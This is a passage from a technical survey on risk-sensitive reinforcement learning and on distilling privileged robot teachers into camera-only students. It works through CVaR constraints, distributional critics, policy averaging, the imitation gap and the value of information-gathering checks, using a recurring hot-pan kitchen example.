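where $\hat{J}_C$ is the average cost of the latest episodes and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 0.02 burns per episode, the latest average is 0.05, and $\eta$ is 10. The weight then rises by 0.3. If the next average is 0.01, it falls by 0.1. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) treats this comparison of average cost with a budget as the standard method.

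*SafeDojo* (2026) gives the main argument for the constrained approach, which is that with a fixed penalty, training can keep favouring high-reward runs whose cost exceeds the acceptable level. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA applies this approach to vision-language-action models, with a separate cost limit for each kind of harm. *ShieldVLA* (2026) objects that the multiplier tends to oscillate, that results depend heavily on training settings, and that the limit applies only to expected cost.

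The last objection matters most for a teacher with exact knowledge. If the limit is two burns per hundred episodes, a teacher that knows which pans are hot could deliberately use both by grasping hot pans with a bare gripper when the mitt is unusually far away. The limit should be zero for hazards that the teacher can always avoid.

An average can also hide rare disasters. If 98 episodes out of 100 cost nothing and two cost 50 points each, the average is 1, the same as if every episode had cost 1. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, therefore adjust the multiplier according to the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst cases. For a total cost $C$ it is

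$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, as in their experiments, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. In the example with two disasters, the five worst episodes out of a hundred cost 50, 50, 0, 0 and 0, so the CVaR is 20. If every episode costs 1, the CVaR is 1.

The training signal in their crowd simulator penalizes collisions as well as closeness. A collision carries a penalty of 3 points, the maximum for one step, and the penalty falls steeply with distance. One of their policies used the same circular regions as Yao and colleagues but set the multiplier with the CVaR rule. When some pedestrians sped up mid-test, it collided in 25.12% of episodes, compared with 30.08% for the method of Yao and colleagues. When pedestrians streamed across the robot's path, the rates were 25.52%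 and 26.80%. The CVaR rule probably accounts for part of this improvement, though both policies still collided often in crowds unlike those in training.

### Training on the spread of outcomes

Risk-sensitive training changes what the policy maximises. Many reinforcement learning methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come and that engineers discard after training. An ordinary critic estimates the average. A distributional critic instead predicts a whole range of possible returns, where a return is the total reward from now on. It outputs $N$ equally likely values $\theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_N$, and the algorithm combines them into one number with unequal weights:

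$$V_\beta = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[ g_\beta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right) - g_\beta\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right) \right] \theta_k.$$

The function $g_\beta$ determines the weights. Two common choices are

$$g_\beta^{\text{CVaR}}(\tau) = \min\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\beta},\, 1\right), \qquad g_\beta^{\text{Wang}}(\tau) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. CVaR averages the worst share $\beta$ of the returns and ignores the rest, so $\beta = 1$ is neutral and values near 0 are very cautious. (The formula for costs counts the other way, with 0.95 meaning the worst 5%.) The Wang distortion keeps every outcome but shifts weight toward the bad ones when $\beta$ is positive and toward the good ones when it is negative. At $\beta = 0$ it is neutral.

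Suppose a robot can squeeze past a pedestrian or take a wide detour. The detour always returns 5 points. Squeezing past has five equally likely returns: −10 if the pedestrian steps into its path, and otherwise 9, 10, 10 or 11.

| Way of combining the five returns | Weights, from worst to best | Value of squeezing past | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
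| CVaR, β = 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Wang, β = 0.5 | 0.366, 0.231, 0.177, 0.136, 0.090 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Wang, β = −0.5 | 0.090, 0.136, 0.177, 0.231, 0.366 | 8.4 | 5 |

A neutral policy squeezes past, and both cautious settings lead to the detour. The detour is worth 5 in every row, because reweighting equal numbers doesn't change their average. Likewise, if the critic's inputs show that a pan is cold and a bare grasp is certain to succeed, no setting of $\beta$ gives the mitt a higher value than the bare grasp. Risk-sensitive training produces a margin only where the critic predicts a spread of outcomes, so the critic's inputs determine which uncertainties affect the policy.

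Choi and colleagues gave their critic the robot's own observation history. An unseen obstacle therefore widened the range of returns the critic predicted, and a cautious setting could make the robot leave a margin for that obstacle. With the narrow field of view, switching the same policy from its neutral setting to CVaR at $\beta = 0.25$ reduced collisions from 1.15 to 0.67 per episode and average reward from 459 to 404.

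In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot with both distortions. They made $\beta$ an input to the policy, so an operator can change it while the robot is walking. On a simulated obstacle course with the cautious setting, the robot descended steep stairs safely on every attempt but did not try to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into a deep pit. With a risk-seeking setting, it attempted every obstacle, usually got over the barrier and usually fell on the stairs. The policy received a map of the terrain height around the robot, so it had information about all of these obstacles. It was uncertain only whether the robot would keep its footing.

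### Copying a risk-averse teacher from depth images

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) combined this training method with distillation. They simulated the Toyota HSR, a wheeled robot with one arm and a head-mounted depth camera that points down at the area in front of it. In the navigation task, the robot had to bring its gripper to a target point among fixed obstacles and a randomly moving cylinder. In the picking task, it had to lift a cube from a table and hold it at a target position.

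The teacher received a ground-truth scan of the heights around the robot. It trained in 4,096 parallel simulations, with $\beta$ drawn at random between −1 and 1 for the Wang distortion and between 0.01 and 1 for CVaR. The student received 87-by-58-pixel depth images instead of the height scan, along with the robot's own state, the target and $\beta$. It started from the teacher's weights with a new image encoder in front. For the first 600 training episodes, the teacher controlled the robot and only the encoder was trained. Then the student took control and the whole network was trained on the teacher's labels, as in DAgger.

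The navigation reward shows how a teacher can learn to avoid collisions without a large penalty for them. Before a common scaling factor was applied, the robot earned 150 points for reaching the target and lost 5 for a collision. A collision also ended the episode, so the robot's larger loss was the chance to earn the 150 points. The robot lost 0.03 points for each step, and a further term deducted points for the steps remaining when an episode ended early, which removed the incentive to crash to save time.

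The teacher had incomplete information about the cylinder. Its policy received a "masked" position, presumably available only while the cylinder was in view, with up to 5 centimetres of noise. The critic always received the exact position. Neither the policy nor the critic received the cylinder's velocity. The student had only the depth images to locate the cylinder.

The critic's predictions include the spread from the cylinder's future movement, but not from uncertainty about its current position. Risk-averse weights therefore apply only to uncertainty about future movement. The policy can still learn to allow for an imprecise or missing position, but it learns this from the ordinary average over many training episodes, and raising the risk setting $\beta$ adds little to that part of its caution.

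Groom and colleagues tested each navigation policy on 800 runs per risk setting, 25 in each of 32 environments unseen in training, and compared the teacher's and student's rewards term by term. The difference stayed roughly constant across risk settings, and they take this as evidence that the student had copied how the teacher's behaviour changes with $\beta$. However, the difference would also stay constant if $\beta$ hardly affected either policy. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that competing rewards can hide risk-aware behaviour in these tasks. The risk-aware students were also about as successful as students with neutral teachers.

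Terms with small weights, such as the penalties on acceleration, transferred less well. Those penalties had weights of 0.0025 or less, while progress toward the target had a weight of 10. Groom and colleagues explain that the heavily weighted terms dominate the teacher's behaviour, which gives the student more of that behaviour to copy. Acceleration may also be unusually hard to copy, because small errors in the student's actions make the robot jerk. Either way, a student may not reliably copy a precaution that the teacher learned from a mild penalty.

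Students showed caution most clearly in the picking task, where Groom and colleagues put the cube near the limit of the robot's reach and ran each setting 800 times. Risk-averse students had a better average return over their worst 20% of runs. Risk-seeking students tried to grasp the cube sooner, which gave them a higher average return but more variable results, because some of the hurried grasps were poor. The pattern weakened at the extreme settings of −1 and 1. Only the Wang distortion worked for this task, because the teachers using CVaR failed to learn it.

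In picking, however, the student had much less to recover from its camera. It received the cube's position numerically, with the same masking and noise as the position given to the teacher's policy, and the distance between gripper and cube. The best evidence for copied caution therefore comes from the task where the teacher's and student's information differed less. In navigation, where the student had to find the cylinder in its depth images, the evidence is the roughly constant difference in rewards.

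Together, the results make it likely that a student can copy caution about random events if it can perceive what the caution depends on. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) also supports this, since removing the teacher's margin for uncertain walking speeds raised its camera-based student's collisions with people from 10.8% to 15.3%. Groom and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, so it is unknown whether the copied caution would carry over to a real HSR.

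They also did not test hidden hazards. The cylinder could approach from outside the camera's view, but the reported contact rates don't separate those collisions from the ones the student could have seen coming. When the cylinder was in view, its shape was enough to identify it as something to avoid. Neither task included an object like the pan, which can look the same whether it is dangerous or harmless.

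## What a student learns when it cannot see the hazard

In the hot-pan records, the same image appears with two different actions, grasping the pan directly and fetching the mitt first, but the student can learn only one rule for that image. Once training has converged, that rule is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the states that produce the same image. If hot pans are rare, the average is close to what the teacher does with cold ones.

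### Averaging over states that look alike

Let $h$ be the student's observation history, and let $P(s \mid h)$ be the share of training records with that history in which the simulator state is $s$. For continuous actions such as velocities, the usual loss is squared error. The student outputs one action $a$ for each history, and the teacher's mean action for that history is

$$\bar a(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s).$$

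The student's expected loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) - a \rVert^2 \mid h\big] = \lVert a - \bar a(h) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) - \bar a(h) \rVert^2 \mid h\big].$$

Only the first term depends on the student, and it is zero when $a = \bar a(h)$, so the best student outputs the mean action. The second term is the variance of the teacher's actions among states that look alike, and training cannot remove it.

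Suppose that 5% of identical-looking pans are hot, and that the teacher approaches a cold pan at 1.0 metres per second and a hot one at 0.2. The student approaches every pan at

$$0.95 \times 1.0 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.96 \text{ m/s},$$

almost five times the teacher's speed for a hot pan. Its remaining loss is about 0.03. A student that approached every pan at 0.2 metres per second would be as careful with hot pans as the teacher, but its loss would be 0.61, twenty times higher. Training on squared error steers the student away from the cautious policy.

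The mean can also be an action the teacher never takes. If the mitt hangs 60 centimetres to the left of the pan, the teacher's gripper heads for either the mitt or the pan, while the student's heads for a point 3 centimetres to the left of the handle.

For a choice among discrete actions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, and the average is a mixture of probabilities:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s).$$

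The expected loss again has a part that the student can change and a part that it can't:

$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid h) \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \mathcal{H}(\bar\pi) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{student}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{H}$, the entropy of the mixture, does not depend on the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best student therefore matches the mixture, grasping the pan directly with probability 0.95 and fetching the mitt with probability 0.05, whatever the pan's temperature.

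Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the cross-entropy result under the name "policy averaging". In their notation, a function $f$ turns the state into what the student observes, and $\mu$ is the distribution of states in training. The imitating student then satisfies

$$\pi^{\text{IL}}_f(o) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big].$$

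The proposition assumes that the student can represent any function of its observations and that training finds the minimum of the loss. Real networks only come close to this. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) gives an equivalent description of the ideal student, which at each step draws a state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do there. With the pan, the student in effect guesses a temperature and acts as though the guess were certain.

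### An agent looking for a lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a one-dimensional world. An agent starts in the middle of a line of cells numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent can see only $i$ cells in each direction. It remembers everything it has seen and done.

The teacher's input includes the goal's position, so it walks straight there. Until an end of the line comes into view, the student's observations don't show which side the goal is on. Among training states that look the same to the student, the teacher goes left in half and right in the other half, so the student moves left or right with probability one half at every step. Once the student sees an end, its observation determines where the goal is, and it walks straight there.

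The best policy with the same limited view is to choose one direction and keep going until the end is visible, then turn round if the goal isn't there. With $N = 10$ and a view of one cell, this takes 19 steps on average, compared with 10 for the teacher. The student's random walk takes 81 steps on average to bring an end into view, and 91 in total to reach the goal. The student therefore takes 81 more steps than the teacher, 9 because of its limited view and 72 because it copied a teacher that can see further.

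Weihs and colleagues also trained students in a two-dimensional version. The students did almost as well as their view allowed when the teacher had the same view, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further than they could.

### What the averaging costs in the kitchen

The pan problem divides in the same way. Suppose again that 5% of identical-looking pans are hot. The robot loses 100 points for grasping a hot pan without the mitt, 1 point for fetching the mitt, and nothing for grasping a cold pan without it. For simplicity, the robot chooses only once whether to use the mitt.

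- The teacher fetches the mitt only for hot pans, so its expected cost is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$.
- A camera-only policy that always grasps directly has an expected cost of $0.05 \times 100 = 5.00$. One that always fetches the mitt has a cost of 1.00, which is the best that any camera-only policy can do.
- The distilled student fetches the mitt for 5% of pans, chosen at random. It grasps 95% of the hot pans with a bare gripper, so its expected cost is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 1 = 4.80$.

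Out of 10,000 pans, 500 are hot, and the student burns its gripper on 475 of them. The teacher burns it on none.

The imitation gap is the shortfall in a student's performance that arises because its teacher acts on information the student lacks. Weihs and colleagues instead use the term for the difference between the two policies, and *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses it for the mismatch in what the two can observe. Here the gap is $4.80 - 0.05 = 4.75$ points. Not knowing the temperature accounts for 0.95 of these, which is the difference between the teacher and a policy that always fetches the mitt. The remaining 3.80 points come from copying the teacher, because a policy with the same camera could have avoided them by always fetching the mitt.

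With $p$ for the base rate, $L$ for the cost of a burn and $c$ for the cost of the mitt, the two parts are

$$\underbrace{(1-p)\,c}_{\text{missing information}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{(1-p)(pL - c)}_{\text{copying}},$$

as long as $pL$ is greater than $c$, so that always fetching the mitt is the best camera-only policy. The first part doesn't depend on how bad a burn is. If a burn costs 1,000 points instead of 100, the missing information still accounts for 0.95 points, but the loss from copying rises from 3.80 to 46.55. The student's behaviour is the same in both cases, because neither the teacher's actions nor the frequency of hot pans has changed.

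### Frequency without stakes

Many deployed robots take whichever action the student rates most probable rather than choosing at random. In the pan example, this student never fetches the mitt, so its expected cost is 5.00. It would fetch the mitt only if more than 50% of the identical-looking pans were hot. Fetching the mitt minimizes expected cost whenever $pL$ exceeds $c$, which here means a base rate above 1%. At base rates between 1% and 50%, the student therefore burns its gripper on every hot pan, even though it would do better to fetch the mitt every time. At a base rate of 40%, its expected cost is 40 points, compared with 1 point if it always fetched the mitt.

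Engineers often judge a student by how frequently it chooses the same action as the teacher. For the pan, this ranks the policies in exactly the wrong order:

| Camera-only policy | Agreement with the teacher | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action (never the mitt) | 95% | 5.00 |
| Random choice, mitt for 5% of pans | 90.5% | 4.80 |
| Always the mitt | 5% | 1.00 |

No student can agree with the teacher more often than

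$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\max_a \bar\pi(a \mid h)\Big],$$

and for the pan this ceiling is 95%. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, derive the ceiling for a problem outside robotics, in which a policy decides which medical test or other measurement to pay for next. Their teacher knows the correct diagnosis and the results of tests that nobody has ordered yet. Their student knows only the results so far. Using groups of similar cases, they estimate the ceiling at between 30% and 53% across their data sets. Changing the student's network moved its accuracy by about one percentage point at most on average, which supports their view that the missing information is the main limit.

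However, the same student matched or outperformed existing methods for choosing measurements. On a brain tumour data set, it achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of ordering every test. Disagreeing with the teacher about which test to order next may do little harm, since another test may be nearly as useful. Engineers therefore have to measure the harm from disagreements directly, because a student that rarely agrees with its teacher may still perform well, and one that agrees 95% of the time may still be unsafe.

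Copying the teacher can also leave the student without any safe action. Suppose there are now two identical-looking pans, one hot and one cold, and the robot needs only one. The teacher always takes the cold pan with a bare gripper, so the mitt never appears in the training data. The student chooses between the pans at random and burns its gripper half the time, for an expected penalty of 50 points, compared with 1 point for fetching the mitt.

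Weihs and colleagues tested a problem of this form, called Poisoned Doors. Three of its four doors open freely. One has a reward of 2 points behind it and the other two have penalties of 2 points, in a new order each time. The fourth door always gives 1 point but requires a fixed ten-digit code. The teacher knows which door has the 2-point reward and opens it, so it never enters the code. A student that copies the teacher should choose among the three free doors at random, for an average of −0.67. In the experiment, pure imitation methods, including DAgger, scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, because each digit has three possible values, which makes 59,049 codes to try. A method that switches to learning from reward wherever the student cannot reproduce the teacher's action found the code.

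### Training scenes with more hot pans

The student's policy is an average over the training data, weighted by frequencies in the simulator rather than in real kitchens. Engineers often make hazards more common in training than in real use so that the teacher gets enough practice with them, but this also changes the student's policy. If a share $q$ of the training pans are hot, the student fetches the mitt with probability $q$. In a kitchen where 5% of pans are hot, its expected penalty is then $5 - 4q$.

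| Share of hot pans in training | Cost if the student chooses at random | Cost if it takes the most probable action | Approach speed with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.80 | 5.00 | 0.96 m/s |
| 30% | 3.80 | 5.00 | 0.76 m/s |
| 60% | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.52 m/s |
| 95% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 m/s |

Extra hazards in training make this student safer, and at a 60% share the student that takes its most probable action matches the best camera-only policy. The improvement depends on choosing a share that suits these stakes. Suppose the robot also takes pans out of a cupboard, where one in a thousand is hot. A bare grasp there loses 0.10 points on average and fetching the mitt loses 1.00, so the mitt isn't worth fetching. But if 60% of the cupboard pans in training are hot, a student that takes its most probable action fetches it every time.

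A more deliberate version weights each training record by the points lost if the student gets it wrong. Grasping a hot pan directly loses 99 more points than fetching the mitt first, and fetching the mitt for a cold pan loses 1 point. If each hot-pan record counts 99 times as much as each cold-pan record, a student that takes its most probable action switches to the mitt when the base rate of hot pans reaches 1%, which is the correct threshold.

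This shows that the usual losses cause the neglect of stakes, which isn't inherent in learning from a teacher. But setting the weights requires knowing how much harm each mistake would eventually cause in each state. Reinforcement learning produces this kind of estimate, but plain copying doesn't. Weighting also fails for the choice between two pans, because the mitt isn't recorded and so there is nothing to weight.

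### More data, larger networks and DAgger

With 100 records of identical-looking pans, the share of hot ones might be 3% or 8% by chance. With a million records, it will be very close to 5%. More data bring the student closer to the average policy, which loses 4.80 points. A larger network still can't tell the pans apart, and longer training only brings the training loss closer to the minimum set by the variance or entropy of the teacher's actions.

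*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) reported an early example of this limit. A policy that cloned an expert with access to the full state learned quickly at first, but its performance then levelled off below that of a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

DAgger doesn't remove the floor either, because the teacher still chooses its labels by temperature. It can even make the student less careful. Fetching the mitt takes many time steps, and in the teacher's own runs the arm moves toward the mitt only if the pan is hot. A student trained on these runs alone will tend to keep going once its arm has started toward the mitt, because in its data the pan is always hot when the arm is in that position. Song and colleagues call this the "latching effect". With DAgger the student controls the arm, so the arm's position no longer depends on the temperature. In 95% of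 the records where the arm is moving toward the mitt, the pan is cold and the label is to return to the pan. The student then rarely completes the trip, and its cost rises from 4.80 toward 5.00.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured the effect of missing information in four simulated tasks. In Corners, an agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target in one of the four corners. Only the teacher knows which corner. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid with randomly placed obstacles, and a collision ends the episode. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it. CollectHealth is a navigation task in three dimensions. The success rates, averaged over five training runs, were:

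| Task | Teacher | Behaviour cloning | DAgger | Reinforcement learning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 100% | 24% | 38% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 100% | 12% | 15% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 100% | 28% | 84% | 78% |

In Corners and TunnelVision, policies with the student's inputs succeeded every time when they learned from reward, so the student's failures there come from copying the teacher rather than from missing information. An agent in Corners can visit all four corners in 28 moves, but the teacher only ever needs to visit one. Behaviour cloning's 24% success rate is close to the 25% expected from choosing a corner at random and staying there. The student's inputs include its previous move, so latching is a likely explanation.

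DAgger helped a great deal in CollectHealth, where many of the cloned student's failures must have come from unfamiliar situations. It made almost no difference in TunnelVision, the task most like avoiding a hazard. In the fourth task, a continuous control problem with partly masked images, DAgger's average return was lower than behaviour cloning's, and both were far below the teacher's.

Missing information is the most plausible cause of the gap between student and teacher. In a control experiment, Mammadov and colleagues repeated the training with students that received the same information as the teacher, and the imitation methods matched or came close to the teacher in every task. They also removed most of the gap by restricting what the teacher could use.

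### When copying is safe

The average causes no loss if the teacher does the same thing in every state that looks alike to the student. Mammadov and colleagues write this condition as

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S,$$

where $a^T$ is the teacher's action, $o^T$ is what the teacher observes and $o^S$ is what the student observes. Once the student's observation is fixed, nothing else the teacher knows may change its action. A student with memory can use its whole observation history in place of $o^S$.

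The student needs only the information that changes the teacher's actions. If the teacher fetches the mitt for every pan, the student can copy it without distinguishing hot pans from cold ones. Similarly, the simulator may store each pan's exact weight, but the student doesn't need it if the teacher lifts every pan the same way. When a hidden quantity does change the teacher's action, the student averages over the different actions, even if nobody thinks of that quantity as a hazard.

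Song and colleagues measure how far a teacher is from meeting the condition. Their action-prediction error is the probability that the teacher's action differs from the most likely one, given everything the student has observed:

$$\varepsilon^{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \max_a \bar\pi(a \mid h)\Big].$$

If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the ideal student loses at most twice the sum of these errors over all time steps. The error for the pan is 0.05, so with penalties of up to 100 points, the limit for one decision is $2 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 10$ points. The actual loss is 4.75 points. Because the limit grows in proportion to the largest possible penalty, a small error guarantees a small loss only when that penalty is also small.

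### Hazards that leave some trace

A camera often provides some evidence of a hazard, and one might hope that this is enough. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, proved that it may not be. Their result concerns environments in which observations always carry a minimum amount of information about the state. If two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction $\kappa$ of that amount:

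$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1 \quad \text{for all beliefs } b, b'.$$

The matrix $\mathbb{O}$ contains the probability of each observation in each state. With $\kappa = 0$ some differences may be completely hidden, and with $\kappa = 1$ every observation identifies the state.

The proposition holds for every $\kappa$ strictly between 0 and 1. It constructs an environment with two states, two observations, two actions and a single decision, in which the distilled student falls short of the best policy with the same observations by at least

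$$\frac{(1-r)(1-\kappa)}{4}.$$

Here $r$, also between 0 and 1, is the reward for acting correctly in the less important state. The shortfall remains even with unlimited data. It does not depend on who controls the robot during data collection, so it also applies to DAgger. The proof covers a family of losses that includes the usual cross-entropy.

Their example translates into pans as follows:

1. Some cold pans have a visible film of frost, and hot pans never do. With $\kappa = 0.2$, one cold pan in five is frosty.
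2. The example sets the share of hot pans at 44%, so that exactly half of the pans without frost are hot.
3. Fetching the mitt for a hot pan earns 1 point, and grasping a cold pan directly earns $r = 0.01$. The wrong action earns nothing.
4. The teacher fetches the mitt for hot pans only. For pans without frost, the student therefore learns to fetch it half the time, and earns $(1 + r)/4$, or about 0.25 points per pan.
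5. Always fetching the mitt for these pans would earn 0.5 points.

About 89% of pans have no frost, so the student loses 0.22 points per pan overall, slightly more than the guaranteed minimum of 0.198. It earns about half of what it could with the same camera. The student can tell from frost that a pan is certainly cold, but it still chooses by frequency for pans without frost, even though some mistakes are much worse than others.

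Cai and colleagues also give a condition under which distillation does work, the deterministic filter condition. In words, the first observation must identify the starting state. After that, if the robot knew the previous state, its last action and its new observation must be enough to identify the present state. Let $\delta_s$ be the belief that the state is certainly $s$, let $B_1$ be the Bayesian update of the starting probabilities $\mu_1$ after the first observation, and let $U_t$ be the update at each later step. The condition requires functions $\psi_t$ such that

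$$B_1(\mu_1; o_1) = \delta_{\psi_1(o_1)}, \qquad U_t(\delta_{s_{t-1}};\, a_{t-1}, o_t) = \delta_{\psi_t(s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_t)} \quad \text{for } t \ge 2,$$

for every state and observation that can occur. The robot can then work out the state one step at a time from its history, even if no single image after the first shows it.

Suppose the robot knows that a pan starts out cold and puts it on a lit burner itself. If pans in the simulator heat up predictably, the history determines the pan's temperature at every moment, although the pan looks the same throughout. If the pan is already on the stove when the robot comes in, the first observation doesn't determine its temperature. In other cases, the history determines the hazard only at first. For example, the robot may see a person step behind a shelf, but if the person can then leave unseen, their position becomes uncertain.

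When the condition holds, the student can learn a decoder, a function that takes the previous state, the last action and the new observation and returns the present state. The simulator supplies the true states during training. On the robot, the decoder uses its own previous output in place of the true previous state, and the teacher's policy chooses an action based on the decoded state. Cai and colleagues prove that the number of training episodes needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the chance of any decoding error during an episode is at most $\varepsilon$, and each of $T$ steps gives a reward of at most 1, the student's expected total reward is at most $T\varepsilon$ below the teacher's. The number of episodes needed also grows with the number of distinct observations, so this version of the guarantee has little direct use for camera images.

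The condition is stricter than necessary because it requires the history to determine the whole state, when determining the teacher's action would be enough. Experiments by Song and colleagues still support its emphasis on predictable changes. They trained students to control simulated walking bodies from the last few camera images. When the same action in the same state always had the same result, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning without a teacher. When they added random noise to the motors in two of the tasks, reinforcement learning generally outperformed DAgger by a margin that grew with the noise, and it sometimes improved further with more images per decision. In the noisy humanoid task, the DAgger students did not improve with more images, probably because random disturbances make old images less informative about the present.

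## Why the student does not learn to check for hazards

So far the robot has either grasped the pan directly or fetched the mitt first. It could also let a drop of water fall on the steel and fetch the mitt only if the water hisses. This is by far the most efficient safe policy in the pan example, but a teacher that reads the temperature from the simulator never tests the pan, so the student has no demonstration of the test to imitate. Blind corners pose the same problem. A teacher with access to everyone's position slows down only when someone is behind the corner, so it never demonstrates slowing down to look.

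### What a check is worth

In general, every action both changes the world and reveals something about it, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. An information-gathering action is one that the robot takes for the sake of what it reveals. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023) makes the price of such actions explicit. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action $a_t$ and decides whether to take a measurement ($m_t = 1$) or not ($m_t = 0$), and its score is

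$$\tilde r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - C(m_t), \qquad C(0) = 0, \quad C(1) = k.$$

Suppose that the drop of water costs $k = 0.2$ points in lost time and always gives the right answer. As before, 5% of the pans are hot, a burn costs 100 points and the mitt costs 1. Checking first then has an expected cost of

$$0.2 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25,$$

compared with 1.00 for always fetching the mitt and 5.00 for always grasping directly. The robot burns itself no more often than with the mitt, and it saves three quarters of the cost.

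The check would still be worth making at a higher price. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* defines the expected value of information as the gain in expected score from seeing a result before choosing an action. With $p$ for the base rate, $L$ for the cost of a burn and $c$ for the cost of the mitt, a perfect check is worth

$$\min(pL,\, c) - pc.$$

For the pan, the information from a check is worth $1.00 - 0.05 = 0.95$ points, so the mitt is the better choice only when the penalty for checking exceeds 0.95. This value is the part of the imitation gap that comes from missing information, since a check with no penalty would supply exactly that information. The value can never be negative, because the robot can always ignore the result. A policy that never checks loses at least the value minus the penalty, which here is 0.75 points per pan.

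Whether the robot should check for a rare hazard depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose one pan in a thousand is hot. If the penalty for a burn is 100 points, grasping directly loses 0.10 points on average. A check would save just under 0.10 points, less than its own penalty of about 0.20, so the robot should skip it. If the penalty for a burn is 10,000 points, grasping directly loses 10.00 points on average, using the mitt loses 1.00, and checking first loses about 0.20. The robot should then check every pan, even though 999 checks in a thousand find nothing.

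Real checks also make mistakes. If the water fails to hiss on 10% of hot pans, the robot sometimes grasps a hot pan, and the expected penalty of checking rises from 0.25 to about 0.75 points. If 5% of pans are hot and a burn carries a 100-point penalty, the check stops being worthwhile when it misses more than about 15% of hot pans.

### A teacher with nothing to find out

A teacher that knows the temperature would lose 0.2 points by making a check that can't change its decision, so reinforcement learning trains it not to check. A student that copies the teacher's action probabilities then gives the check a probability of zero.

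DAgger does not teach the student to check for hazards. Suppose the student happens to splash some water on a hot pan. The teacher labels the next moment "fetch the mitt", so the student can learn what a hiss means. But the teacher already had the pan's temperature from the simulator, so its label for the moment before the splash was also "fetch the mitt". Because the teacher's label is never "splash water", the student learns how to respond to a hiss but not to test the pan.

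The student may even copy the teacher's confidence. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes this in language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. The teacher receives an extra written instruction for the task, and the student has to match the teacher's behaviour without it. In one example, the teacher solved the task in two steps. The student also took two steps and ended with the same kind of closing call, but it queried the wrong tool, declared the task finished before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. According to the paper, the student can recover only the part of the teacher's behaviour that doesn't vary with the instruction, such as opening confidently and acting decisively. A robot that moves toward every pan without hesitation would be making the same mistake.

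A privileged teacher can demonstrate checks if its task is to choose them. The teacher that Meng and colleagues built for medical tests only selects the next measurement, so the student sees measurements throughout its training. Engineers could build a similar teacher for the kitchen, but training it only to move pans quickly and safely would not be enough. They would have to decide in advance which checks it can choose from and reward it for informing the student.

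### Averaging the teacher's values

A student can also learn how good the teacher considers each action, instead of only which action it takes. This brings the stakes back in, and it leads to a method that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, known as QMDP. The name refers to the Markov decision process, or MDP, which is the same problem with the state fully visible. QMDP works as follows:

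1. For every state $s$ and action $a$, compute $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$, the best total score the robot could achieve by taking $a$ now and seeing the true state from then on.
2. Average these values over the belief $b$, using the probability of each state as its weight.
3. Take the action with the best average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s, a).$$

As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after a single step.

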